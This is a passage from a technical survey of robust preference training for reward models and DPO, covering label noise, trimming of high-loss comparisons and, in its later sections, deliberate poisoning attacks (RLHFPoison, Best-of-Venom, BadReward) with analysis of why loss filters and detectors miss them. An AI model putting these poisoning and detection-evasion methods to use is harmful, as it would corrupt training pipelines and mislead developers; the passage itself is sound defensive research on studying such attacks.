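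A developer could also use the relabelled comparisons to choose η directly, by holding them out of training, training reward models with several values of η, and selecting the value whose model agrees best with the new labels. With 8,000 comparisons, the standard error of each model's accuracy would be about half a percentage point, small enough to detect drops as large as those at η = 0.4.

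## When clean but hard comparisons are discarded

Methods that discard high-loss comparisons remove clean labels along with corrupted ones. This changes the reward model even when every label is clean, because under the Bradley–Terry model some clean labels will favour the worse response, and those labels have the highest loss.

### Trimming clean data stretches the rewards

Suppose one kind of response beats another by a true margin of 1. About 73.1% of labels then favour the better kind and 26.9% the worse, and ordinary training recovers the margin as ln(73.1/26.9) = 1. Labels favouring the worse kind have a loss of 1.31, and the others have a loss of 0.31. Trimming with ε = 0.2 removes the 20% of labels with the highest loss, all of which favour the worse kind. This leaves 73.1 labels against 6.9, so the estimated margin rises to ln(73.1/6.9) = 2.36, and the model predicts that the better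 kind will win 91% of the time instead of 73%.

The minority labels determine the reward scale because nothing else in the data limits the margin. Each label for the better response increases the margin, however large it already is, and each label for the worse response reduces it. Unanimous labels therefore show which response is better but set no upper limit on the margin.

If a share p of the labels favours the better response, trimming a share ε changes the estimated margin to ln(p/(1 − p − ε)). The table gives this estimate for three true margins.

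| True margin | Labels for the worse response | Margin after trimming 5% | After 10% | After 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.21 | 1.46 | 2.36 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 2.54 | 3.83 | Grows without limit |

A reward model trained for only one or two passes will not reach all of these values, but trimming pushes it in the same direction.

Each row describes a dataset in which all comparisons have the same true margin. A real dataset mixes clear comparisons with close ones, and trimming removes the minority labels from the clearest comparisons first. It therefore stretches some margins more than others, which can change the order of responses as well as the scale. Suppose that citing a source adds 1.5 to a response's reward, while being clear and being concise each add 0.8. In each comparison the responses differ in only one of these qualities, and each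 quality accounts for a third of the comparisons. A response that is clear and concise should get 1.6 from these qualities, and one that only cites a source should get 1.5. If a developer trims 5% of the whole dataset, all the removed labels come from the comparisons about sources, because the minority labels there have a loss of 1.70, against 1.17 for the other two qualities. The reward for citing a source rises to 3.23 while the other two stay at 0.8, so the model wrongly ranks the response that only cites a source above the one that is clear and concise.

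Small-loss selection has the same tendency. CRM, which trains two reward models on each other's low-loss comparisons, drops 20% of every batch even when no labels have been flipped. Zhang and colleagues evaluated CRM by its reward models' ranking accuracy and by the win rates of policies trained with it, neither of which directly shows whether the reward scale is stretched.

### How many clean comparisons a filter removes

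Zhang and colleagues tested how well the loss identifies flipped labels when 40% of all labels are flipped, apparently using the Skywork-Reward data. Of the 40% of comparisons with the highest loss under the finished CRM model, 83% had flipped labels. The figure was 78% for a reward model with ordinary training, and random selection would give 40%.

Out of every 100 comparisons, the 40 with the highest loss under CRM therefore include about 33 flipped ones and 7 clean ones. Dropping these 40 would remove 83% of the flipped comparisons and about 11% of the clean ones. With the ordinary reward model, dropping the 40 highest-loss comparisons would remove about 15% of the clean ones.

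These rates are much less attractive when few labels are wrong. The next table is a hypothetical illustration that assumes a filter removes 83% of flipped comparisons and 11.3% of clean ones at every corruption rate.

| Flipped labels in the dataset | Share of the data dropped | Dropped comparisons that were flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 83% |
| 20% | 26% | 65% |
| 5% | 15% | 28% |
| 1% | 12% | 7% |

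When 5% of comparisons are mislabeled, almost three quarters of the comparisons the filter drops are clean. Mislabeled comparisons make up most of what it drops only if they are more than about 12% of the dataset.

A real filter would probably do somewhat better at low corruption rates, because a model trained on cleaner data ranks comparisons more accurately and a developer who expected few errors would drop only the comparisons with the highest losses. Some of the "clean" comparisons in the test may also have had wrong labels before anyone added flips. Still, the same number of false alarms makes up a larger share of the dropped comparisons when there are fewer errors to find. A developer can have careful annotators relabel 200 of the dropped comparisons, which would measure the share with wrong labels to within about seven percentage points.

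The false-alarm rate averages 11%, but it could also be much higher in one part of the data. CRM's uneven scores across RewardBench categories would be consistent with that. When Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with its original labels, CRM raised accuracy on reasoning from 74.7% to 84.3% but lowered it on safety from 68.7% to 56.3%. They compared CRM with ordinary training in eight combinations of dataset and flip rate, not counting one row that looks like a copying error. CRM did better on reasoning in all eight and worse on Chat Hard, the category of deliberately difficult pairs, in five. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether discarding comparisons caused the lower scores.

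### A controlled study of hardness and label noise

Researchers usually cannot measure how many hard examples a filter discards, because they don't know which examples are hard. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, solved this problem for image classification by setting the hardness themselves. They assigned each of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, one of five levels of hardness and one of five levels of label noise. At the highest noise level, they replaced each label with a random one with 40% probability.

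They built three versions of the dataset, each making some classes hard in a different way. In the first, the hardest classes had a sixteenth as many images as the easiest. In the second, the hard classes contained varied images, while the easy ones consisted largely of altered copies of a few originals. In the third, they shifted the images of hard classes towards the boundary with another class, without crossing it.

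The network's loss rose and its confidence fell with label noise and with all three kinds of hardness. Three measures taken over the whole of training also responded to noise and hardness in the same way: the total loss, the share of passes in which the network predicted the given label, and the average lead of that label over its closest rival.

Only one measure, which Forouzesh and Thiran call static centroid distance, rose with label noise but not with hardness. It is the distance between the network's internal features for an image and the average features of all images with the same label, measured when the network first reaches 50% accuracy on its training data. Hard images of a class move closer together in feature space as the network learns, while a mislabelled image often stays apart because it looks different from the other images with its label.

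This measure works best combined with accuracy over training, which separates the easy examples from the rest. A filter using both caught most of the wrong labels and kept most of the hard examples in all three versions of the dataset, while filters based on other measures usually did only one of these. Networks trained on the combined filter's selection did best overall, although a filter based on total loss did slightly better for two kinds of hardness and much worse with rare classes. The combined filter also gave the highest test accuracy on two datasets with real annotation errors.

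The measure probably loses its advantage on comparisons. Let x be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other, and let c be the average of x over the dataset. The squared distance from the average is

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·c + ‖c‖²

Reversing the label turns x into −x, which changes only the middle term. That term depends on x·c, the margin under a linear reward with weights c. A hard comparison that this linear reward ranks wrongly therefore looks the same as a flipped one, just as it does under the loss. With 200 classes of images, the average for each class carries specific information about what belongs in it, but a comparison has only two possible labels, so a single average has to cover every topic. Separate averages for each topic might restore some of the advantage.

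### Evidence for dropping hard comparisons

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several passes and recorded the loss of every comparison in each pass. They then selected three subsets, each containing half the data. The "robust" half had the lowest average loss, the "non-robust" half had the highest, and the "ambiguous" half, which overlaps with the other two, had the loss that varied most between passes. They trained a new reward model on each half and on the full data, and then trained a policy against each reward model. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with reference answers. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

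| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness: wins / losses | Harmlessness: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7 / 21.6 | 64.3 / 17.7 |
| All data | 32.0 / 25.0 | 40.3 / 20.7 |
| Non-robust half | 20.3 / 30.0 | 34.0 / 20.0 |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3 / 47.4 | 23.3 / 18.0 |

The robust half produced a better policy than the full data on both tests. This is good evidence that some comparisons in HH-RLHF do harm, but it does not show that correctly labelled hard comparisons do. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, as earlier estimates suggest, and nearly all the wrong ones have a high loss, they could make up almost half of the non-robust group. The examples in the paper's appendix also suggest that this group contains wrong labels. In one, the preferred response explains how to steal a neighbour's jewellery. The ambiguous examples are closer to ties, such as two reasonable sets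 of instructions for making pizza. But the ambiguous group may contain many wrong labels too, because a comparison whose label the model memorizes between one pass and the next would also have a loss that varies a lot.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a different explanation in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They argue that even correct comparisons can be too difficult for a model, and they test this with DPO. They split the training data in half at random, trained a model on each half, and measured its loss on the other half. They did this for three splits and averaged each comparison's three losses. Memorization cannot lower these losses, as it can in CRM's subset experiment. Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the comparisons with the lowest average loss, starting with the easiest.

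They kept the easiest 50% of the comparisons in UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, measures how often a language-model judge prefers a policy's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training | Mistral-7B: win rate | Length-controlled | Llama-3-8B: win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
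| DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| With suspected wrong labels flipped | 13.1 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| With label smoothing | 12.7 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 25.3 | 24.9 |

Flipping and smoothing, the usual treatments for wrong labels, helped very little, while discarding half the data helped a lot. The gain may be overstated, because Gao and colleagues chose the 50% share using results on the same 805 prompts, though with a different judge.

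They also flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of comparisons in Argilla-7K, a small and carefully curated dataset. Performance still fell when training reached those comparisons, and they conclude that label errors are not the main reason. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because flipping a whole group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. The result suggests that most of the hard labels were correct, but it doesn't show how much the incorrect ones contributed to the fall in performance.

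The most persuasive evidence for the capacity explanation comes from models of different sizes. On the same dataset, the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Model size does not affect whether a label is correct, so the additional comparisons that helped the larger model were probably correct. But larger models may also tolerate wrong labels better, which would produce a similar trend.

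### Evidence for keeping them

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They compute the margin of every comparison under an existing DPO policy, unrelated to the model they want to train, and keep only the 10% with the smallest margins. They argue that the gradient is larger when the margin is close to zero than when it is large and positive. That argument assumes all margins are positive, but the method ranks margins by their signed value, so it first selects the comparisons whose labels disagree most strongly with the policy, which are the first ones a loss filter would drop.

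They tested the selection on explicit Bradley–Terry reward models with 2 billion parameters. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent, first for a random 10% of the data and then, after the arrow, for the 10% with the smallest margins.

| Training data | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Overall | Overall with all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 51.6 → 63.4 | 55.9 → 55.3 | 68.8 → 70.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward | 64.3 → 77.9 | 63.4 → 61.4 | 71.9 → 75.9 | 78.1 |
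| UltraFeedback | 59.8 → 64.3 | 68.9 → 69.0 | 70.2 → 73.3 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 69.4 → 71.0 | 75.6 → 69.9 | 73.9 → 75.2 | 75.6 |

The selected comparisons were clearly more useful than the same number of random ones. Qi and colleagues also claim that the selected comparisons beat the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases, but their reported scores show this in only 11 of 20 cases, and using all the data gave a higher overall score on three of the four datasets.

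Selecting low-margin comparisons raised accuracy on Chat Hard for all four datasets and lowered it on reasoning for three. CRM, which discards high-loss comparisons, has roughly the opposite effect, improving accuracy on reasoning but often reducing it on Chat Hard. This is indirect evidence that the comparisons that loss filters discard help a reward model handle difficult chat pairs.

When Qi and colleagues applied their selection to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model scored 70.5%, against 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for the full data. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues, who also trained reward models on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the lowest margins and found that they did worse than guessing. The two groups used different test sets, but the source of the margins probably matters more. Wang and colleagues used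 ten reward models trained on the same labels, whose combined margins tracked GPT-4's judgment closely. If the margins Qi and colleagues took from an unrelated policy are only weakly correlated with whether a label is correct, the lowest tenth will still contain many correct labels.

There may be a limit even with such margins. On SHP, keeping only the lowest 5% gave an overall score of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. The lowest 5% could contain more wrong labels or be too little data. A random 5% sample would have helped separate these explanations.

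Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that some comparisons harm DPO, but they argue against discarding them. They count a comparison as hard when its two responses received almost equal ratings. When they trained on equal-sized samples from UltraFeedback, the samples with smaller rating gaps produced worse policies. Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the comparisons with larger gaps. It then uses the remaining 7,387 comparisons for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the policy to imitate the preferred response and ignores the other one.

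With Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% for DPO to 14.4%, and the ordinary win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. On Arena-Hard, another prompt set judged by a language model, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. With the same first stage, fine-tuning on the hard comparisons gave a higher length-controlled win rate than discarding them. The benefit was limited to the closest comparisons. When Pang and colleagues treated about half of the dataset as hard, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, well below that of ordinary DPO.

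They also reran Selective DPO on Llama-3-8B with a newer judge. Its ordinary win rate was 30.4%, above DPO's 16.8%, but its length-controlled win rate was 8.9%, slightly below DPO's 9.4%. Much of Selective DPO's advantage may therefore come from its tendency to produce longer responses, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all close comparisons alike. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored the responses to each prompt and grouped the third of the data with the most varied scores. They split the rest by average score to separate prompts whose responses were all good from those whose responses were all poor. They then trained on each third with DPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval for Llama-3-8B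 trained on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scores, good responses | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| Similar scores, poor responses | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Varied scores | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Random third | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| All data | 18.2 | 17.5 |

Prompts with several good responses were by far the most useful under SimPO. Their advantage was smaller under DPO, and it disappeared for Mistral-7B on this benchmark. On a smaller dataset with human labels, all the groups scored within about one percentage point of each other.

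### Different meanings of "hard"

The studies disagree partly because they sort comparisons by different measures.

| Study | What makes a comparison hard | Model trained on the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | High or variable loss during training | Reward model, then a policy |
| Gao and colleagues | High loss under models that have not seen it | DPO policy |
| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative margin under an unrelated policy | Reward model or DPO policy |
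| Pang and colleagues | Nearly equal ratings | DPO policy with fine-tuning |
| Lee and colleagues | Similar scores for all responses to a prompt | DPO or SimPO policy |

Suppose a careless judge rates the worse of two responses 9 and the better one 3. The label is wrong and the comparison will probably have a high loss, so Selective DPO would drop it, while a method that selects small or negative margins would choose it early. MixDPO would treat the comparison as easy because its rating gap is large, and would train on it with the full DPO loss.

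Suppose two good responses have ratings of 8 and 7.75. MixDPO would treat this comparison as hard. If a model scores the two responses equally, the label's loss is 0.69, which is lower than the loss of any label that prefers the response the model scores lower. A filter that drops the top 10% by loss would usually keep this comparison.

In a third case, a proof with a subtle error is rated 2 and the correct proof is rated 9. The rating gap is large, but a weak model may prefer the wrong proof because it reads better. Only a measure based on the model would count this comparison as hard. It fits the definition of a hard comparison exactly, and such comparisons are the most important for a reward model to learn from.

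A finding about one of these groups may not apply to another. For example, Pang and colleagues show that near ties are still useful under a different loss, but this does not contradict the claim that high-loss comparisons can exceed a model's capacity.

### Whether findings from DPO apply to reward models

DPO and reward models use the same logistic loss, but some of the explanations for why hard comparisons harm DPO do not apply to reward models. One is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-probability ratios. Pang and colleagues suspect that nearly identical responses make the problem worse. A reward model assigns scores rather than probabilities to responses, and shifting both scores equally does not change their order. Xie and colleagues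 also found that comparisons between similar responses produce small gradients in reward models, so near-duplicates should have little influence on training.

MixDPO's remedy, supervised fine-tuning, does not transfer directly to reward models either. It teaches a policy what to write but has no direct effect on a reward model's scores. Fang and colleagues do add a text-generation term when they train reward models, but it acts on the layer that produces text. The benefit of good responses under SimPO may be similarly limited, because a policy can imitate a good response, while a reward model learns only from the difference between two responses.

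The capacity argument is more likely to carry over. If a reward model lacks the features that explain a correct label, it can only fail to fit the label or memorize it, and memorizing it may distort other scores. But Gao and colleagues tested this only with DPO, and they warn against applying it directly to RLHF. They also judged success by win rates, which measure how good a policy's responses are on ordinary prompts. A reward model trained on easy comparisons could do well on a similar test and still incorrectly score the difficult responses that a policy produces later.

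Qi and colleagues used the same selection for DPO and for reward models. Training on the selected 10% beat training on the full dataset on seven of eight measures with DPO, and on 11 of 20 with reward models. They suggest that the selection suits DPO better because it uses a margin from DPO.

### Conditions that make harm more likely

Low corruption is the clearest warning sign that a filter is discarding clean but hard comparisons, because there are few wrong labels to remove. Trimming also stretches the reward scale, which is harder to justify when corruption is low. Wrong labels shrink the margins, and trimming partly restores them when 20% of labels are wrong, but trimming 20% of the comparisons when only 1% are wrong mostly inflates margins that were already about right.

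Comparisons on rare topics are vulnerable to being discarded because they contribute so little to the total loss. In Forouzesh and Thiran's image study, reducing the number of images in a class raised its loss, even though the images were no harder. If a preference dataset has 100,000 comparisons and 300 of them concern drug interactions, a filter that drops 5% of the dataset could remove all 300, and they would make up only 6% of the comparisons it drops. Overall accuracy would barely change. Developers can detect this by comparing the share dropped from each topic with the average.

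A weak model discards more comparisons than a strong one would need to. If the best cutoffs found by Gao and colleagues applied to reward models, filtering data for a 14-billion-parameter model with the cutoff that suits a 3-billion-parameter model would needlessly discard 17% of the dataset. In their test, a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the data helped somewhat in training a 7-billion-parameter model, but the larger model's own ranking worked better.

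Filtering can discard a correct label when the worse response contains a subtle error and the better one is less polished. A reward model that has learned to value fluent writing will assign a high loss to a label that prefers a clumsy but correct answer. This does not always happen, since CRM improves results on reasoning, where many pairs also differ by a single mistake. The risk is greatest when most training labels favor the more polished response, because the filter then treats the exceptions as labeling errors.

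Disagreement between groups of annotators can look exactly like label noise. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer blunt feedback on their writing and 20% prefer gentle feedback. The pooled labels split 80 to 20, and trimming 20% removes every label from the smaller group. Random flips could produce the same split. The labels alone are not enough to tell the two causes apart, but records of who gave each label can help. Random errors appear across all annotators and change when the same person labels the pair again, whereas annotators with a real difference in preference give the same label again.

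## How the methods fare against deliberately poisoned comparisons

Most of the tests so far flipped labels at random, and the guarantees for symmetric losses and rDPO also assume that flips are independent of content. An attacker can instead choose flips that all push the reward model in the same direction, and can target comparisons where a wrong label is unsurprising.

### How a poisoned comparison can have an ordinary loss

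Suppose a dataset includes 100 comparisons between equally good responses that differ mainly in length, and honest annotators prefer the longer response in 50 of them. Reversing 25 labels at random leaves the expected split at 50 to 50, but an attacker who reverses 25 labels that favour the shorter response changes the split to 75 to 25 in favour of the longer one.

At the start of training every label has a loss of 0.69, so the loss cannot distinguish flipped labels from honest ones. Once the reward model has learned the new 75–25 split, it scores the longer response higher by ln 3, or 1.10. The flipped labels then have a loss of 0.29, while the 25 honest labels that still favour the shorter response have a loss of 1.39. Trimming the ten comparisons with the highest loss therefore removes only honest labels and raises the margin to ln(75/15), or 1.61. If comparisons of this kind make up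 a tenth of the dataset, the attacker has changed only 2.5% of all labels.

The guarantees for trimming allow an adversary to choose the labels, but they also require the coverage condition of Mandal and colleagues. That condition fails here because few other comparisons isolate the effect of length.

### A loss filter against flips that favour long answers

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of a loss filter against label flips chosen by an attacker. They trained an explicit reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF, using labels marking the less harmful response, and then trained LLaMA-7B against it with reinforcement learning. Their attack reversed 5% of the labels so that longer answers won. As a defence, they removed the 5% of training examples with the highest loss and retrained.

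| Measure | Original labels | Poisoned | Poisoned, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the safer response | 69.92% | 68.95% | 69.93% |
| Reward model prefers the longer response | 41.52% | 50.17% | 49.45% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 63.10 | 85.63 | 76.83 |
| Harmful answers from the policy | 7.41% | 9.90% | 11.96% |

The filter undid about 39% of the increase in answer length, but only 8% of the reward model's shift towards longer responses. It also raised the share of harmful answers, measured with a separate moderation model, from 9.90% to 11.96%. This may be because the filter discarded correct but difficult safety comparisons along with the poisoned ones. The reported results cannot confirm this explanation, because they do not include a run with the filter on the original labels or any measure of variation between runs.

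The reward model's accuracy on safety would have been a poor warning of harmful answers. Poisoning barely changed it, and filtering returned it to its original value, although the filtered policy gave more harmful answers than either of the other policies. In another run, Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels, chosen at random from comparisons in which the shorter response had been preferred. Accuracy was then 69.86%, almost the same as with the original labels, but 13.65% of the policy's answers were harmful.

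Accuracy is more informative when developers calculate it separately for each kind of prompt. In a version of the attack that targeted only questions beginning with "How", accuracy on those questions fell from 70.97% to 60.15%, while accuracy on other prompts rose slightly. The reported figures imply that "How" questions made up less than a fifth of the test pairs, so overall accuracy fell by only about 1.5 points. Developers with trusted labels could find the damage, but only if they checked the right group of prompts.

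### Looking for poison in the data

An attacker may also be able to add new comparisons. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons that rewarded favourable or unfavourable mentions of a particular company, organisation or group. The additions amounted to 1% of SHP and 4.6% of a subset of HH-RLHF. The reward models' accuracy on clean HH-RLHF comparisons was 71.8% with and without the poison. But the poisoned reward models scored a poisoned response above the response people had originally preferred 88% of the time, compared with 22% for the clean model.

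Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that detection is ineffective against this attack, but they based this on text similarity and did not run a detector. The poisoned responses closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning, so a search for unusual text would probably miss them. But all 2,000 comparisons added to HH-RLHF mentioned the same name, so counting names might have revealed the poisoning. Counting would be less useful against an attacker who wanted to promote a tone or an opinion.

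They had more success with the idea of using separate data for the reward model and for the policy's supervised fine-tuning. In the main experiments, the poison reached both stages. To approximate separation, they had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policy's outputs. It selected few responses that mentioned the target until most of the available responses did. They did not train the policy further on those choices, so the experiment does not show how a full training run would turn out.

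Separation does not repair a reward model whose own data are poisoned. It may still limit the damage, because if the policy's samples rarely mention the target, the reward model has few such responses to reward. In the 24 attacks, every policy that mentioned the target as intended in more than 5.3% of its samples after fine-tuning went on to learn the behaviour. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that poisoning only the reward model would work mainly for targets that the policy already mentions fairly often, but the 5.3% threshold comes from a correlation across attacks that poisoned both stages. A smaller reward model was not a reliable defence, since on SHP it preferred the poisoned responses just as often as the larger one did.

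Some poisoned comparisons have correct labels. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack on reward models for text-to-image generators. An outsider submits slightly altered images, and honest annotators choose the better image in each pair. The alterations are almost invisible to people but change how the reward model represents the image. In a small blind study, annotators chose the image the attacker wanted in 91.67% of pairs. Relabelling would therefore leave nearly all of the poison in place, and flipping or softening the labels would make them less accurate.

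Duan and colleagues tested several detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% or 5% of clean comparisons. The table gives the percentage of poisoned comparisons that four of them caught.

| Reason for flagging a comparison | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual representation of the preferred image | 6.4 | 23.8 |
| Unusual difference between the two representations | 1.1 | 5.3 |
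| Low reward for the preferred image | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Small or negative margin | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The last detector is equivalent to a loss filter. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 4.5% of the poison, slightly less than random selection would, even though its reward model had been trained on clean data. The best detector caught 23.8%, but with 2% of comparisons poisoned, as in the main experiments, it would flag about ten clean comparisons for every poisoned one. Duan and colleagues warn that it may have partly detected which image generator the attacker used.

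These detection rates do not carry over directly to language models, because it is harder to change a text unnoticed than an image. Duan and colleagues also expect robust training to offer limited protection, though they did not test this. They argue that regularization would weaken the poisoned preference, but the model would still learn its direction from the ranking loss.

### Trimming by potential impact

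Yang and colleagues designed Trim-K, a defence for DPO that does not use the loss to select comparisons. As described earlier, flipping a comparison changes its gradient by βv for a log-linear policy, where v is the difference between the features of the two responses. The length of this vector, s = β‖v‖, measures how much damage a flip could do. s does not depend on which response the label favours, so an attacker cannot change it by flipping the label. Trim-K drops the K comparisons with the largest s before training, without trying to identify the wrong labels. A softer version keeps them at reduced weight.

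The same calculation works for an explicit reward model that is linear in fixed features, where flipping a label changes the gradient by the feature difference. If the whole network is trained, the change depends on the current parameters, so the ranking can shift during training.

The guarantee compares the gradient that Trim-K uses on the attacked data with the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full clean data. Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K largest values of s, and s′ the next largest value. The two gradients differ by at most

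(S + K·s′)/N + K·s′/(N − K)

The first term covers the information lost by dropping comparisons, and the second covers flips among the comparisons that remain. Dividing by the curvature of the loss turns this into a bound on the distance between the trained parameters, which in turn limits the KL divergence between the policies. The result holds for any choice of flips, under these assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear and its feature vectors have bounded length.
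- Training stays within a fixed distance of the starting parameters.
- K is at least as large as the true number of flips.
- Every training step uses the full dataset.

However, this bound gives no reason to prefer Trim-K to ordinary DPO. Without any defence, K flips can change the average gradient by at most S/N, and the bound for Trim-K is S/N plus two more terms. For example, if K is 100 and there are 1,000 comparisons, of which 100 have s = 2 and the rest have s = 0.5, the bound for ordinary DPO is 0.20. Trim-K reduces the part due to flips to 0.06, but dropping data adds 0.25, for a total of 0.31. The true loss from dropping data is probably much smaller than 0.25, because the remaining comparisons partly replace the dropped ones. Yang and colleagues say that the theorem does not rank methods.

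### How Trim-K, Dr. DPO and rDPO performed

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from SHP, using a log-linear policy on frozen text embeddings. They reversed 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the comparisons with the largest impact, and in a combination that pushed training towards a policy the attacker chose. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy trained with ordinary DPO on clean data, so lower is better. The penalty helps keep the parameters close to their starting values.

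| Method | Random | Largest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

rDPO was by far the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, where it ended almost four times as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO. Dr. DPO did nearly as badly. It gives more weight to labels that the policy already predicts, and Yang and colleagues point out that these can be the poisoned ones. At the setting they used, Dr. DPO ranks models in the same order as the sigmoid loss, so the result is also indirect evidence about bounded losses. KL divergence also counts changes in reward scale, so it may exaggerate the damage to the ranking of responses.

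Unlike Dr. DPO, KLDPO gives extra weight to comparisons with a high loss. It scored 0.107 against the targeted attack, but it also scored 0.089 when no labels were flipped, so it seems to limit how far any data, clean or poisoned, can move the policy.

Trim-K did very well when the attacker ranked comparisons by the same score as the defender, because it removed every flipped label. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped labels, along with about 27,800 clean comparisons. About 27,800 of the remaining 112,000 comparisons were still flipped, so the corruption rate fell only from 30% to 25%, and Trim-K performed worse than undefended DPO.

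Adding the penalty to Trim-K helped, but the policy still finished 21.2 units from the clean solution in parameter distance. It had started about 20.2 units away, halfway between the clean solution and the attacker's target, which were 40.3 units apart. By this measure, leaving the policy untrained would have been slightly better than training it on the attacked data with the best version of the defence.

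Most of the benefit also came from the penalty. In a smaller test on SHP with a targeted attack on 20% of labels, the penalty alone reduced the KL divergence from 0.074 to 0.039, and trimming 16% of the data as well reduced it only to 0.038. When the attack covered only 5% of labels, defending against it did more harm than good. The versions with a penalty were at least twice as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO on all three datasets tested.

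### Scattered, close and concentrated flips

Random and targeted flips have different effects because of how the methods treat a majority. Suppose 90 of 100 comparisons of one kind favour response A, so the true margin is 2.20. Reversing 20% of the labels at random leaves an expected split of 74 to 26. An attacker who reverses 50 of the labels favouring A leaves a split of 40 to 60. If this kind of comparison makes up 2% of the dataset, the attacker has changed only 1% of all labels. The table gives the margin for A that each method would fit.

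| Method | 20% random flips | 50 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 1.05 | −0.41 |
| Trimming 20% | 2.51 | −1.10 |
| R3M, λ = 0.1 | 3.31 | −2.64 |
| Sigmoid loss | Grows without limit | Falls without limit |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 2.20 | −0.69 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.59 | −0.24 |

Every method that increases the margin when labels are flipped at random also strengthens the wrong preference when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. These methods treat minority labels as likely errors, which is correct for random flips but wrong for the attacker's. cDPO does less damage because it shrinks the margin in both cases.

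A loss filter removes honest minority labels on clear pairs before it reaches a flipped label on a close pair, where the two answers score similarly. The sigmoid loss and ROPO both concentrate training on close pairs. The attack in RLHFPoison mostly flipped labels on pairs that a clean reward model scored similarly, yet the filter still reduced the lengthening of answers somewhat. Some of the flipped labels must therefore have had a high loss, probably because shorter answers were usually the safer ones in that dataset.

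Exchanging selections between two models should help little with either kind of attack, because both models would learn the same pattern from the same poisoned labels.

The next table separates measured results from inferences. Results for scattered flips come from different settings, including robot control and image data.

| Family | Scattered flips | Close pairs | Concentrated flips |
|---|---|---|---|
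| Trimming by loss | Helps (measured) | Less lengthening but more harmful answers (measured) | Strengthens a false majority (inferred) |
| Trimming by impact | Almost no effect (measured for DPO) | No reliable effect (inferred) | Depends on which comparisons the attacker chose (measured for DPO) |
| Bounded losses | Help with ranking (measured) | Little protection (inferred) | Strengthen a false majority (inferred, with indirect support from Dr. DPO) |
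| Peer selection | Helps (measured) | Little protection (inferred) | Both models learn the same error (inferred) |
| Reweighting by margin | Helps with ranking (measured for DPO) | Can give poisoned labels more weight (inferred) | Much worse than ordinary DPO (measured for Dr. DPO) |

The method of Driss and colleagues learns weights from trusted comparisons, so the weights do not depend on the majority in the training data. If the trusted set included the kind of comparison that the attacker changed, its labels would favour A, and the flipped labels would lose weight. Ten trusted labels would usually be enough to tell a true rate of 90% from an observed rate of 40%. The length example, where the attacker moved the split from 50% to 75%, would take about 50. A developer would need that many for every kind of comparison an attacker might target. Trusted labels would also not expose altered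 inputs such as those in BadReward, because the labels on those comparisons are already correct.

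## What robust reward training changes in the policy

A robust training method can change both how a reward model ranks responses and how far apart it scores them. Both changes affect the policy trained with it.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

As described earlier, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives each response y the probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model. The reward enters only as r/β, so multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. A training method that doubles all the margins therefore halves the KL penalty, even if the developer changes no setting.

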